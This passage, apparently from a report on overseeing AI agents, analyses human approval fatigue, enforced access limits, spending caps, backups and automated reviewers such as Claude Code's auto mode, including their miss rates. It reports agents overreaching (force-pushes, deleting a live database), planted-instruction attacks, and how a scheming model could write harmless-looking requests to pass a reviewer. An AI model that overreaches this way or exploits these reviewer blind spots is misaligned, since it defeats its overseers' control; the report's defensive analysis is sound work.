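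Experiments with agents support the claim about shortcuts. Dissanayake's programmers often accepted code that had passed the tests, and Anthropic's testers refused less often later in a session. But these experiments lasted for single sessions, so they couldn't measure a gradual loss of skill. That problem differs from fatigue because a tired reviewer may recover after a night's sleep, while someone who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice.

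The evidence on lost skill comes mainly from uses of AI and automation other than agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study of doctors who had used AI to help them look for abnormal tissue during colonoscopies. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that people become worse at supervising agents. It is plausible that people lose skills they don't use, whatever the technology. How quickly this happens with agents and which skills go first are open questions.

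Dissanayake's study is weak evidence against a rapid decline, since people who often delegated to agents fixed about as many defects as people who rarely did. With only 36 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which approvals from tired people make future agents worse, but this is more speculative, and they give no evidence that it has happened.

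Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. But people may improve if they learn what they missed. After the programmers in Dissanayake's study saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They had also had more practice by then, and because every participant saw the results, the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Reviewers seldom get that kind of feedback in ordinary work.

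### When a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable

Ben Green makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies depend on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they do badly. The promise of human review can then legitimise a faulty system, because officials and vendors can point to the reviewer when someone questions the system and blame the reviewer for missing its harmful decisions.

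Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims, and a caseworker has to confirm each rejection. If she catches 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the agency still rejects about 4.3% of valid claims. It can truthfully say that a person confirms every rejection, but most of the people the software wrongly rejects still lose their benefits.

How much harm the oversight rule does depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the agency would have rejected the software, the rule has led it to adopt a bad system. If it would have used the software with no reviewer, even a weak reviewer helps some claimants. Green would make agencies justify using the system at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. That seems right for private companies too, since a company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it relies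 on them.

### Which remedies people have tested

If people tire of approval prompts, an obvious remedy is to save the prompts for actions that matter. In one of Yan's two tests of this idea, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% among those who answered all 18 prompts. But 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may not tire anyone, in which case the experiment couldn't show much benefit from reducing fatigue.

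In another group, participants wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups. Yan can't say why they approved so much, but the result suggests that users who write rules may not have set firm limits.

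The evidence is stronger for giving people more informative approval prompts. Hossain and colleagues compared the ordinary prompt with three others. Adding the exact details of the action reduced approvals of forbidden actions from 55% to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced them to 32.5%. A prompt that used the same information to state the action's overall effect, for example that the attached file contained raw invoice data, reduced them to 24.2%. This last improvement is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more.

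These displays also made people refuse more legitimate requests. Volunteers refused 8.3% of them with the ordinary prompt and 14.2% with the summary of effects. If ten out of 1,000 requests were harmful, the summary would stop about three more harmful actions and about 58 more legitimate ones. That would be worthwhile if the harmful actions were large bank transfers, but not if they were wrong calendar entries. The median decision time also roughly doubled, from 16 seconds to 33.

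Hossain and colleagues tested only 20 unpaid volunteers per display and didn't register their analysis in advance. They also gave the volunteers correct summaries, whereas in practice software has to work out an action's effects. Their software detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. When it misses one, the reviewer may see a reassuring summary of a harmful action.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a final study with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

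Mitchell and colleagues also propose asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's. Experiments with AI advice suggest that adding steps like this can reduce overreliance, though users may dislike them. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and giving them breaks, based on research into how people monitor other automated systems. Its recommendation of regular practice without AI to preserve skill follows from Bainbridge's argument, but it cites no supporting trial among people who supervise agents. These measures are cheap enough for a company to try, but it should check whether they improve its own reviewers' results.

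A company can check how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among real requests, as airports do when they insert images of threats into baggage scans. Anthropic's experiment used much the same method. If a company planted 20 harmless fakes over a few months, a reviewer as weak as Anthropic's testers would stop about three, and one who catches 40% of errors would stop about eight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed fakes to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training. They also warn that employers could use the records to judge staff performance, and a reviewer who fears a bad score may start refusing anything that looks like a test.

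## Restricting access and making actions reversible

A reviewer who misses most planted errors will probably miss most real ones, so a company also needs limits that work when nobody is paying attention. It can withhold the access an agent would need for some actions and make others reversible. These limits hold whatever the agent decides, provided it can't change them.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

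An instruction such as "never delete live data" is text that the model receives along with the task and the files it reads. It makes a deletion less likely, but the model can still mistake live data for test data or follow an instruction planted by an attacker. If the agent's credentials permit deletion, the database will carry out the command. With an enforced limit, another program, such as the database, rejects the command regardless of why the model sent it.

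South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, compare two ways to let an agent buy a flight. The user can put her credit card details in the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget, which works only if the model obeys and nobody tricks it. Alternatively, a booking service can store the card and enforce a spending limit itself. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions useful because they are easy to write and can express distinctions that formal rules miss, but too unreliable to use alone because a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts.

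*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) offers a short proof of what an enforced limit guarantees. Let B be the ceiling, meaning everything the user has allowed, and let P be the permissions active at the moment. A monitor, which is a program that checks each action, lets an action through only if P includes every permission the action requires. Then

effects of the action ⊆ permissions it requires ⊆ P ⊆ B

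where ⊆ means "is contained in". No action can have an effect outside B, however the model behaves. The assumptions do most of the work here. Every protected action has to pass through the monitor, the agent must have no control over the monitor, and the list of required permissions has to cover everything the action can do. The proof also says nothing about damage inside the ceiling. At PocketOS, the token covered the whole account, so deleting the database was within the limit.

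A system should also refuse any action it can't verify, even during a network failure, according to Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. Refusing is safer, but a fault in the checking service can then stop every agent that depends on it. Each check also adds a small delay.

### Separate accounts and narrower credentials

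An agent with its own account can start with no access and receive only what it needs. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, criticises the common habit of giving agents their users' passwords, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent took an action. With separate accounts, a hosting company could count how many deletions came from agents.

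Somebody has to create each agent's account, choose its permissions and close it when the work ends. A company can manage this, but a person who wants an agent to shop for her often can't give it a separate account. According to NIST, the standards group FIDO is looking at ways to give agents login credentials tied to their users' identities, but this work is at an early stage. Even a separate account can have far too much access, so its permissions still need to be limited.

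The next step is to limit each credential by task and time. A 90-day access token stolen at a random point in its life will work for another 45 days on average, while a 15-minute token will work for seven and a half minutes. Expiry also removes temporary permissions that nobody remembers to withdraw. But it does little against mistakes made during the task. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token with narrower permissions would have helped more than a shorter-lived one.

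NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires a program using a token to prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Some systems keep credentials away from the agent altogether. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one in which a custodian program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that the user approved. The agent then has no credentials to leak, though the company has to protect and maintain the custodian.

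Short-lived tokens need software to renew them, and a long job can stop halfway if renewal fails. How narrow a token can be depends on which permissions the service lets it specify. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system issues a token that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the token correctly but still accepts a message to Bob, because the token specifies neither the recipient nor the content. A company can look for such gaps by trying the forbidden action before the agent starts work.

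Withdrawing a credential blocks later requests, but it doesn't cancel one that a service has already received, and nobody can take back information that has reached its recipient.

### Isolated working environments

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or network. If it contains only copies of files and no live credentials, the agent can ruin the copies but not the originals. A sandbox can also stop actions that a check on commands would miss. For example, the check may detect only that the agent ran a script, while the sandbox blocks the script when it tries to open an outside connection.

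The sandbox has to resemble the real system closely enough to be useful, and someone has to keep it up to date. Copying real customer records into it creates another place they can leak from. The agent's finished work also has to move to the live system eventually, along with any mistakes that nobody caught in the sandbox.

Sandboxes often have openings their builders overlooked, as AI companies found when their test models reached outside systems. In the September 2026 deletion, the links in the developer's test copy would have been harmless in a sandbox with no access to his live files. Zhou and Zhang describe another defence, ZTAC, which works out what a request will actually reach before allowing it and checks again when the access is used.

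Isolation can also apply to combinations of access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* builds on the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent may not have all three of these in one session: input from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send things out or change them. This would stop the mailbox attack that OWASP describes, because the attacker needs all three. In the paper's version, withdrawing access doesn't lift the restriction, because an agent that has read salary records still has them in its context, the text the model works from. The session ends only when the system discards that context.

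This rule greatly limits an email agent, because incoming mail is untrusted, the mailbox is full of private information, and a reply goes to an outsider. The owner would have to send every reply herself. Read strictly, the rule would even stop the agent from filing a message, since that changes the mailbox. By the paper's own account, its method also can't follow data once the agent has passed it to someone unrelated.

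### Caps on spending and volume

Suppose an online shop lets an agent approve refunds under $500. A fraudster finds wording that gets the agent to approve refunds, and in one afternoon it approves 200 of them at $480 each. The shop loses $96,000, although every refund was within the limit. A limit on single refunds can't prevent this because it doesn't cap the total.

The remedy is a cumulative cap. Let T be the total the agent has refunded so far today and r the refund it now wants to make. With a daily cap of $2,000, the payment system allows the refund only if

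r < $500 and T + r ≤ $2,000

Four refunds of $480 bring the total to $1,920. A fifth would bring it to $2,400, so the system holds that refund for a person to decide. The shop can now lose at most $2,000 a day to unreviewed refunds. That could still come to $60,000 over 30 days, so the shop might also add a monthly cap.

The size of the cap is a compromise. If honest refunds average $1,200 a day, a $2,000 cap leaves room for a busy day but also allows $800 in bad refunds on an average day. A lower cap would send more honest customers to the staff. The cap may also be reached when many customers need refunds at once, for example when a faulty batch of headphones brings in 30 valid claims in one morning. A fraudster can use up the cap early in the day and leave everyone else waiting, which is a reason to cap refunds per customer too.

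If the shop runs five agents with separate $2,000 caps, they can pay out $10,000 between them. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example: a user wants one item, and an agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. The agents need a shared total, and the system has to check and update it in a single step. Suppose the total is $1,440 and two agents check it at once. Each finds $560 left and pays out $480, which takes the total to $2,400. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the first agent's $480 before it answers the second.

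If the payment service doesn't respond, the refund may or may not have gone through, so the system should keep the money reserved until the outcome is confirmed. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, which lets the service recognise a duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout. It could split the $480 into two refunds of $240, which would look like new requests. The shop could catch this by requiring an order number with each refund and capping the total per order.

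Caps can also apply to emails, deletions or changed records. A cap of 100 deletions an hour would have stopped the coding agent in the September deletion at 100 files. The same cap wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes separate budgets for an agent's irreversible effects and for the total damage its actions could do. These would cover the PocketOS case, but estimating an action's potential damage is much harder than adding up refunds.

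### Delayed deletion and backups

With delayed deletion, a system hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows. Anyone who notices a mistaken deletion in time can restore the data. The main cost is storage. A company that deletes 1% of its data each day and keeps the deleted data for another 30 days needs about 30% more space. The delay may also conflict with the company's promises to customers, or its legal duty, to erase their information promptly.

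The waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent should depend on how long people take to notice a loss. Two days is plenty for a live database, because customers complain within minutes. It may be far too short for an invoice that an email agent mistook for junk, because the owner might not miss it until the end of the month. The agent also must not have permission to shorten the wait, for example by emptying the trash.

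Delayed deletion doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. An agent that sets every price in a shop to zero has deleted nothing, so the shop also needs to keep earlier versions of its records. A delay can also help with outgoing messages. Holding an agent's emails for ten minutes gives its user time to cancel a bad one. The wait matters little for routine mail but would be a nuisance in an urgent conversation.

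Backups protect data only if the agent can't reach them, and at PocketOS it could. Copies are safer if they are kept under a separate account, preferably with another provider, and if the backup system collects them from the live system. If the live system has to send the copies, its credential should let it add new ones but not change or delete old ones.

A company that backs up once a day will lose half a day's work on average when it restores. Hourly backups cut that to half an hour but cost more. The company should also practise restoring, because an untested backup may not work. Recovery can be slow too, as it was at PocketOS.

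An error that goes unnoticed can spread into the backups. If an agent has been corrupting records for 20 days and the company keeps only 14 days of copies, every copy contains corrupted records. Backups also can't undo a leak or a payment to a fraudster, so the company has to rely on narrow credentials and caps for those.

### Passing authority down a chain

When an agent gives part of its job to another agent, the second should receive no more authority than the first has. Bucci and Lu call this "attenuation". *Bounded Agents* defines a sub-agent's authority as the overlap between the authority of the agent above it and what its own role allows.

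Suppose the shop's manager lets a lead agent read orders, email customers and issue refunds of up to $2,000 a day. The lead agent passes refund claims to a sub-agent whose role covers reading orders, issuing refunds and changing delivery addresses. The sub-agent can read orders and issue refunds, but it can't change addresses because the lead agent can't, and it can't email customers because its role doesn't include that. If its share of the refund budget is $600, it can pass on at most $600 to any agent below it. Software outside the agents must set these permissions and limits, because an agent that set its own could make a mistake or be tricked. The shares must also come out of a single total, or ten sub-agents with $600 each could refund $6,000 a day.

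A service at the end of the chain needs to know who authorized a request. South and colleagues propose building on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards. People use OAuth 2.0 when they let one app read their calendar in another, and OpenID Connect extends it to confirm who the user is. In the proposed design, the user logs in with an identity provider, registers her agent there and signs a "delegation token". This token refers to two others, one identifying her and one identifying the agent, and it can list what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A booking site could then check that the agent acts for the customer and that she has allowed the purchase.

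This is a proposed design, and it helps only with services that adopt it. It also can't verify that the agent understood its task, so an agent with valid tokens can still buy a ticket for the wrong day.

Bucci and Lu warn that people may share their own credentials if a system doesn't let them pass on narrower permissions. They also describe how authority can grow along a chain of delegation when each participant grants slightly more than the task needs. They want services to check authority at the moment of each action, because the user may have withdrawn it since issuing the token. But the user can also withdraw authority while an action is under way, so someone has to decide in advance whether that action may finish.

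### Technical standards for agents

Many of the tools needed to restrict access already exist. OAuth 2.0 tokens can expire and be limited to certain actions. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for one payment of a stated amount instead of general permission to make payments. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to pass the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that the authorisation can be narrowed at each step.

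NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, NIST also published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agents and their users expect detailed control from identity systems that are still maturing. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

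NIST's most specific work on agents so far is a list of ten principles, published in October in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. A log that the agent can't alter should record its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft is at an even earlier stage, at version 0.1 with placeholder text for an abstract.

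A company can already use short-lived access tokens with narrow permissions within its own systems, but it can't yet count on an outside website to recognise its agent or enforce the company's limits.

### Whether narrow access defeats the purpose

People use general agents partly because they can't list every step in advance. An agent that has to find out why sales fell last month may need the sales database, the advertising account or the delivery complaints, and nobody knows which until it has looked. If it can open only the sales database, it may give up or give a confident answer based on the wrong data. South and colleagues partly accept this objection. They think formal permissions work well for things people can list, such as folders, but less well for open-ended tasks. The rules can also become long, and different systems need different ones.

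One proposal is to have a language model turn a user's plain request into formal rules, which she then reviews. For example, she might allow the agent to edit the folders for one project but not the financial ones. The proposal leaves open how accurate the translation would be. A user who approves the rules without reading them would gain little, but she only has to review them carefully once per task.

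The main reply to the objection is that an agent can start with narrow access and get more when the task needs it. Zhou and Zhang suggest doing this in stages. Finding a workable plan may take less access than carrying it out, so the sales agent might first see only a description of each database's contents, without the records. It would then look for a plan that fits its current permissions and ask for more access only if it finds none.

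The access a task needs depends on how the agent does it, so looking first for a plan that needs less access can avoid unnecessary requests. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent can prepare a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission the agent requests, even though the first plan does the job without them. A user who sees only the second plan could easily conclude that the task requires all that access.

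Granting extra access on request works best when requests are uncommon. If an agent does 200 tasks a day and 5% of them need extra access, someone has to consider ten requests. At 50%, there are 100, and approval fatigue returns. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. A company with that many requests should probably make the most common low-risk permissions standing ones.

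Attackers can also try to make an agent ask for more access. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent use its existing permissions from a decision to expand them. If the user has already approved Alice as an email recipient, a trusted directory can supply her address. But a document that tells the agent to copy in Bob can't authorise that, however official it looks. If the agent asks to add Bob, the person deciding should be able to see that the suggestion came from the document.

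Access on demand is least useful when the work is urgent and nobody is available to grant it, or when the agent only reads public websites and there is little to protect. For much other work, a company can keep an agent both useful and restricted by giving it broad access to copies. A coding agent can rewrite or delete anything in a sandbox while it looks for a solution, as long as it has no credentials for the live system.

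## Letting software approve or block actions

An agent's work eventually has to leave the sandbox, and some of its actions then affect live systems. Somebody has to approve those actions, but people who approve many of them stop reading them. AI companies have begun giving this job to a second AI model, which checks each action and either allows or blocks it.

When a model reviews an agent's actions, the user lets the agent act and lets the reviewer approve those actions on her behalf. She can over-delegate to the reviewer as easily as to the agent, since it also makes mistakes, some of them serious. The best-documented reviewer is the automated check in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment where human testers refused only 13.6%.

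### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to speed up the search page of an online shop. The agent reads some files, rewrites a function, runs the shop's tests and then tries to delete an old search index from a shared server.

Claude Code first compares each action with the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. This developer has a rule that allows the test command, so the tests run without further review. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the agent avoid review almost entirely.

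If no rule applies, Claude Code allows most actions that only read files and most edits to files inside the project, so the agent can rewrite the function without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that developers can inspect such edits afterwards with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including the deletion on the shared server. The classifier is a language model with instructions about what to block, including to block when in doubt. It first gives a quick yes or no. If the first answer is to block, it evaluates the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

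The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The classifier caught the most overreach when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

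This design doesn't give the classifier some useful information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

After a block, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again, whether or not the agent recognises that it needs help.

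In March, if a run had no user to ask, Claude Code ended it when it reached the limit. According to *permission modes* in Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. That suits overnight jobs, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each of three dangerous attempts, at least one would get through 43% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts at the same goal probably aren't independent.

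### How often the classifier errs

The 17% comes from tests that Anthropic published in March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. Anthropic took these from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

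The classifier missed nine of 52 overreaching actions, which is too small a sample to estimate its miss rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Its error rate on ordinary actions is much more certain, at about 0.3% to 0.5%, though that figure is based on the work of one AI company.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. At the measured rates, the classifier blocks about 40 harmless actions and lets one or two dangerous ones through. Across the confidence interval, it lets through about one to three dangerous actions. A person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through eight or nine.

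Five out of six blocks in this example are mistakes. That would be intolerable if each one interrupted a person, but usually the agent just has to retry once. W, the loss from blocking something harmless, is therefore very small in the earlier formula for whether a review is worthwhile.

Anthropic could have missed fewer overreaching actions by blocking more harmless ones. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. In the example, adding the second stage spares about 810 harmless actions but lets through roughly one more dangerous one. The second stage is worth adding if that dangerous action would spoil an afternoon's work, but not if it would destroy a customer database.

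Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

The number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm the classifier prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include at least one mistaken block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

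### When a vague request passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program), and the agent might then try a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the shared copy. The user asked for a clean-up but said nothing about overwriting history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

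The current documentation sets a stricter standard. A user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, the user has to name the branch, or line of development, that a force-push would overwrite, not just write "you can force-push". This should help, but the standard is an instruction to a language model, which can misapply it.

A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push any changes. The classifier looks for such limits in the transcript at each check. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the limit no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

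In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 vague requests for software maintenance work. Each request made the user's general aim clear but left open which things the agent should change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far (95% interval, 74% to 87%).

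Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited files to get the same result. But even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they chose ambiguous work. Their figures also depend on their judgment of what each vague request permitted, and some users might have welcomed actions that they counted as overreach. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the test. Even so, the test supports Anthropic's account of where auto mode is weakest. People who write short, vague requests can expect the classifier to miss more than 17% of overreaching actions.

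Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, according to the documentation. This makes vague requests riskier, because the agent is less likely to clarify what the user meant before the classifier has to infer it.

In a later academic test, *Ajar* (2026) compared several defences that limit what agents can do. When the instruction to take an action was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action tested. That is mostly how it should work, since an explicit request is the clearest form of consent. But it means auto mode gives little protection to users who ask for something harmful by mistake, such as by pasting in a command they don't understand.

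Firms hired by Anthropic have also tested auto mode with deliberate attacks, and it stopped most of them, although Willison wants more independent confirmation.

### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real work, mentioned earlier, found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. An AI model scored harm from 0 to 10, and scores of 7 or more counted as serious. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested. The comparison covered only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

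These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurs in 100 of each. The systems flag all the harmful sessions and many harmless ones, for a total of 1,600 in manual mode and 4,200 in auto mode. Harm then appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes are equally safe. Longer auto mode sessions could attract more flags, for example. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out. The bias could also understate auto mode's advantage.

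Apart from the effect of users choosing their own mode, some of the difference may come from permissive rules rather than careless clicking. Many users had written rules that allowed almost any command, so many "manual" sessions may have included commands that nobody approved. Auto mode sets those rules aside. If the rules explain part of the difference, that still favours auto mode, but the comparison is weaker evidence of how well people review what they see.

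A better test would assign users to a mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions. The August change of default was a partial substitute, because many people began using auto mode at the same time for reasons unrelated to their work.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026).

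By November 12, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code still starts with manual approval when a program runs it without a person present, or when an organisation uses the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

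Users can still switch to manual approval, and Anthropic didn't override defaults they had already set. In March, Anthropic intended auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks. As the default, it now also applies to new users who haven't compared the options, including those who would have read each prompt carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, but users who never look at the settings may not see that advice.

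Anthropic writes the default rules, so it can also change the reviewer's authority after the user has accepted it. In March, the classifier blocked agents from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. It now allows such pushes unless their content breaks another rule. Anthropic has also added many new blocks, so auto mode hasn't simply become more permissive. But a company that approved auto mode in spring would need to read the rules again to know what its agents can do without a person's consent.

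There is less published evidence for the October extension. Anthropic says its August figures apply only to Claude Code, where version control can undo many bad edits. An assistant that handles email or documents may take more actions that nobody can undo.

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Duet, an assistant for professionals and small businesses that it announced the same month. Inc. Russia reports that Duet uses the same classifier as Claude Code but also waits for the user's consent before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It can't transfer money between accounts even with the user's approval. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* also reports that sensitive actions need the user's approval. Software reviews the routine actions, so the user sees fewer prompts, mostly about actions that are hard to reverse.

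### A reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. The agent works in a sandbox and has to request approval before doing anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who answers those requests but not the sandbox's limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions instead of three.

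The reviewer caught 90.3% of the examples of overreach that OpenAI's team constructed. Auto mode caught 83% in March, but Anthropic tested it on actions that agents had really attempted, so the two results don't show which product is safer.

OpenAI also reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of a set of requests that users had approved in real use, and treats this figure as a measure of convenience. Since tired users approve nearly everything, the reviewer's agreement with them is weak evidence that the actions were safe.

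Codex's reviewer doesn't review what happens inside the sandbox, so a badly configured sandbox could expose valuable data unchecked. Claude Code can also use a sandbox, but auto mode doesn't require one. Without one, a dangerous command that the classifier misses can access anything the user's account can.

### Whether the agent and its reviewer share blind spots

If the same kind of model proposes and reviews an action, the reviewer may approve it for the same bad reason the agent proposed it. When auto mode launched, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and users could choose the same model as their agent. The classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but Claude Code may use the agent's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable.

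Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer helps because it has a different job. The main agent is trying to finish a task and may treat a refusal as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether to allow one action. Anthropic's reviewer also never reads the agent's reasoning, so it can't accept a persuasive excuse found there. These are good reasons to expect the reviewer to catch some of the agent's mistakes, even if the same model does both jobs.

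Anthropic's 17% miss rate already reflects some of the blind spots the two models share, because the 52 actions were real attempts by Claude. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. Shared blind spots might explain part of this difference, but the synthetic attempts may also have been easier to recognise.

However, the 52 cases include an action only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it later. If a mistaken action looked reasonable to the agent, the classifier and everyone who saw it, Anthropic couldn't have counted it as a miss. The true miss rate may therefore be higher than 17%, and testing more cases collected in the same way wouldn't correct this.

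A model from another company might help, though it could have learned similar habits from similar training data. It would also lack the same information if it received the same transcript. In the September deletion, for example, the agent tried to clear out an old test copy that contained links to live files. The command would look harmless to any reviewer who didn't know about the links. Anthropic has closed one such gap by having Claude Code check for unsaved changes before certain destructive commands and give the result to the classifier.

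Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review isn't meant to protect against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic likewise tuned its classifier to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes.

Willison objects to relying on AI at all for protection against planted instructions, because a model can give different answers to the same input. He prefers a sandbox by default. In August he accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it doesn't catch every dangerous command. An access limit isn't subject to the model's errors, but it can't distinguish good deletions from bad ones. Someone who wants the agent to delete some things therefore still needs a reviewer for those deletions.

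## Raising and withdrawing authority as evidence accumulates

Staged delegation is a procedure for adjusting an agent's authority as a company learns how often the agent errs. The company sets a starting level and decides in advance what evidence would justify letting the agent do more without a reviewer. It then monitors the agent's work and reduces its authority if the agent gets worse or the work changes.

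Suppose an online shop receives 100 refund claims a day, worth $40 each on average, and wants an AI agent to handle them. About 75 are for parcels that never arrived, and the other 25 are for goods that arrived damaged.

### Choosing a starting level

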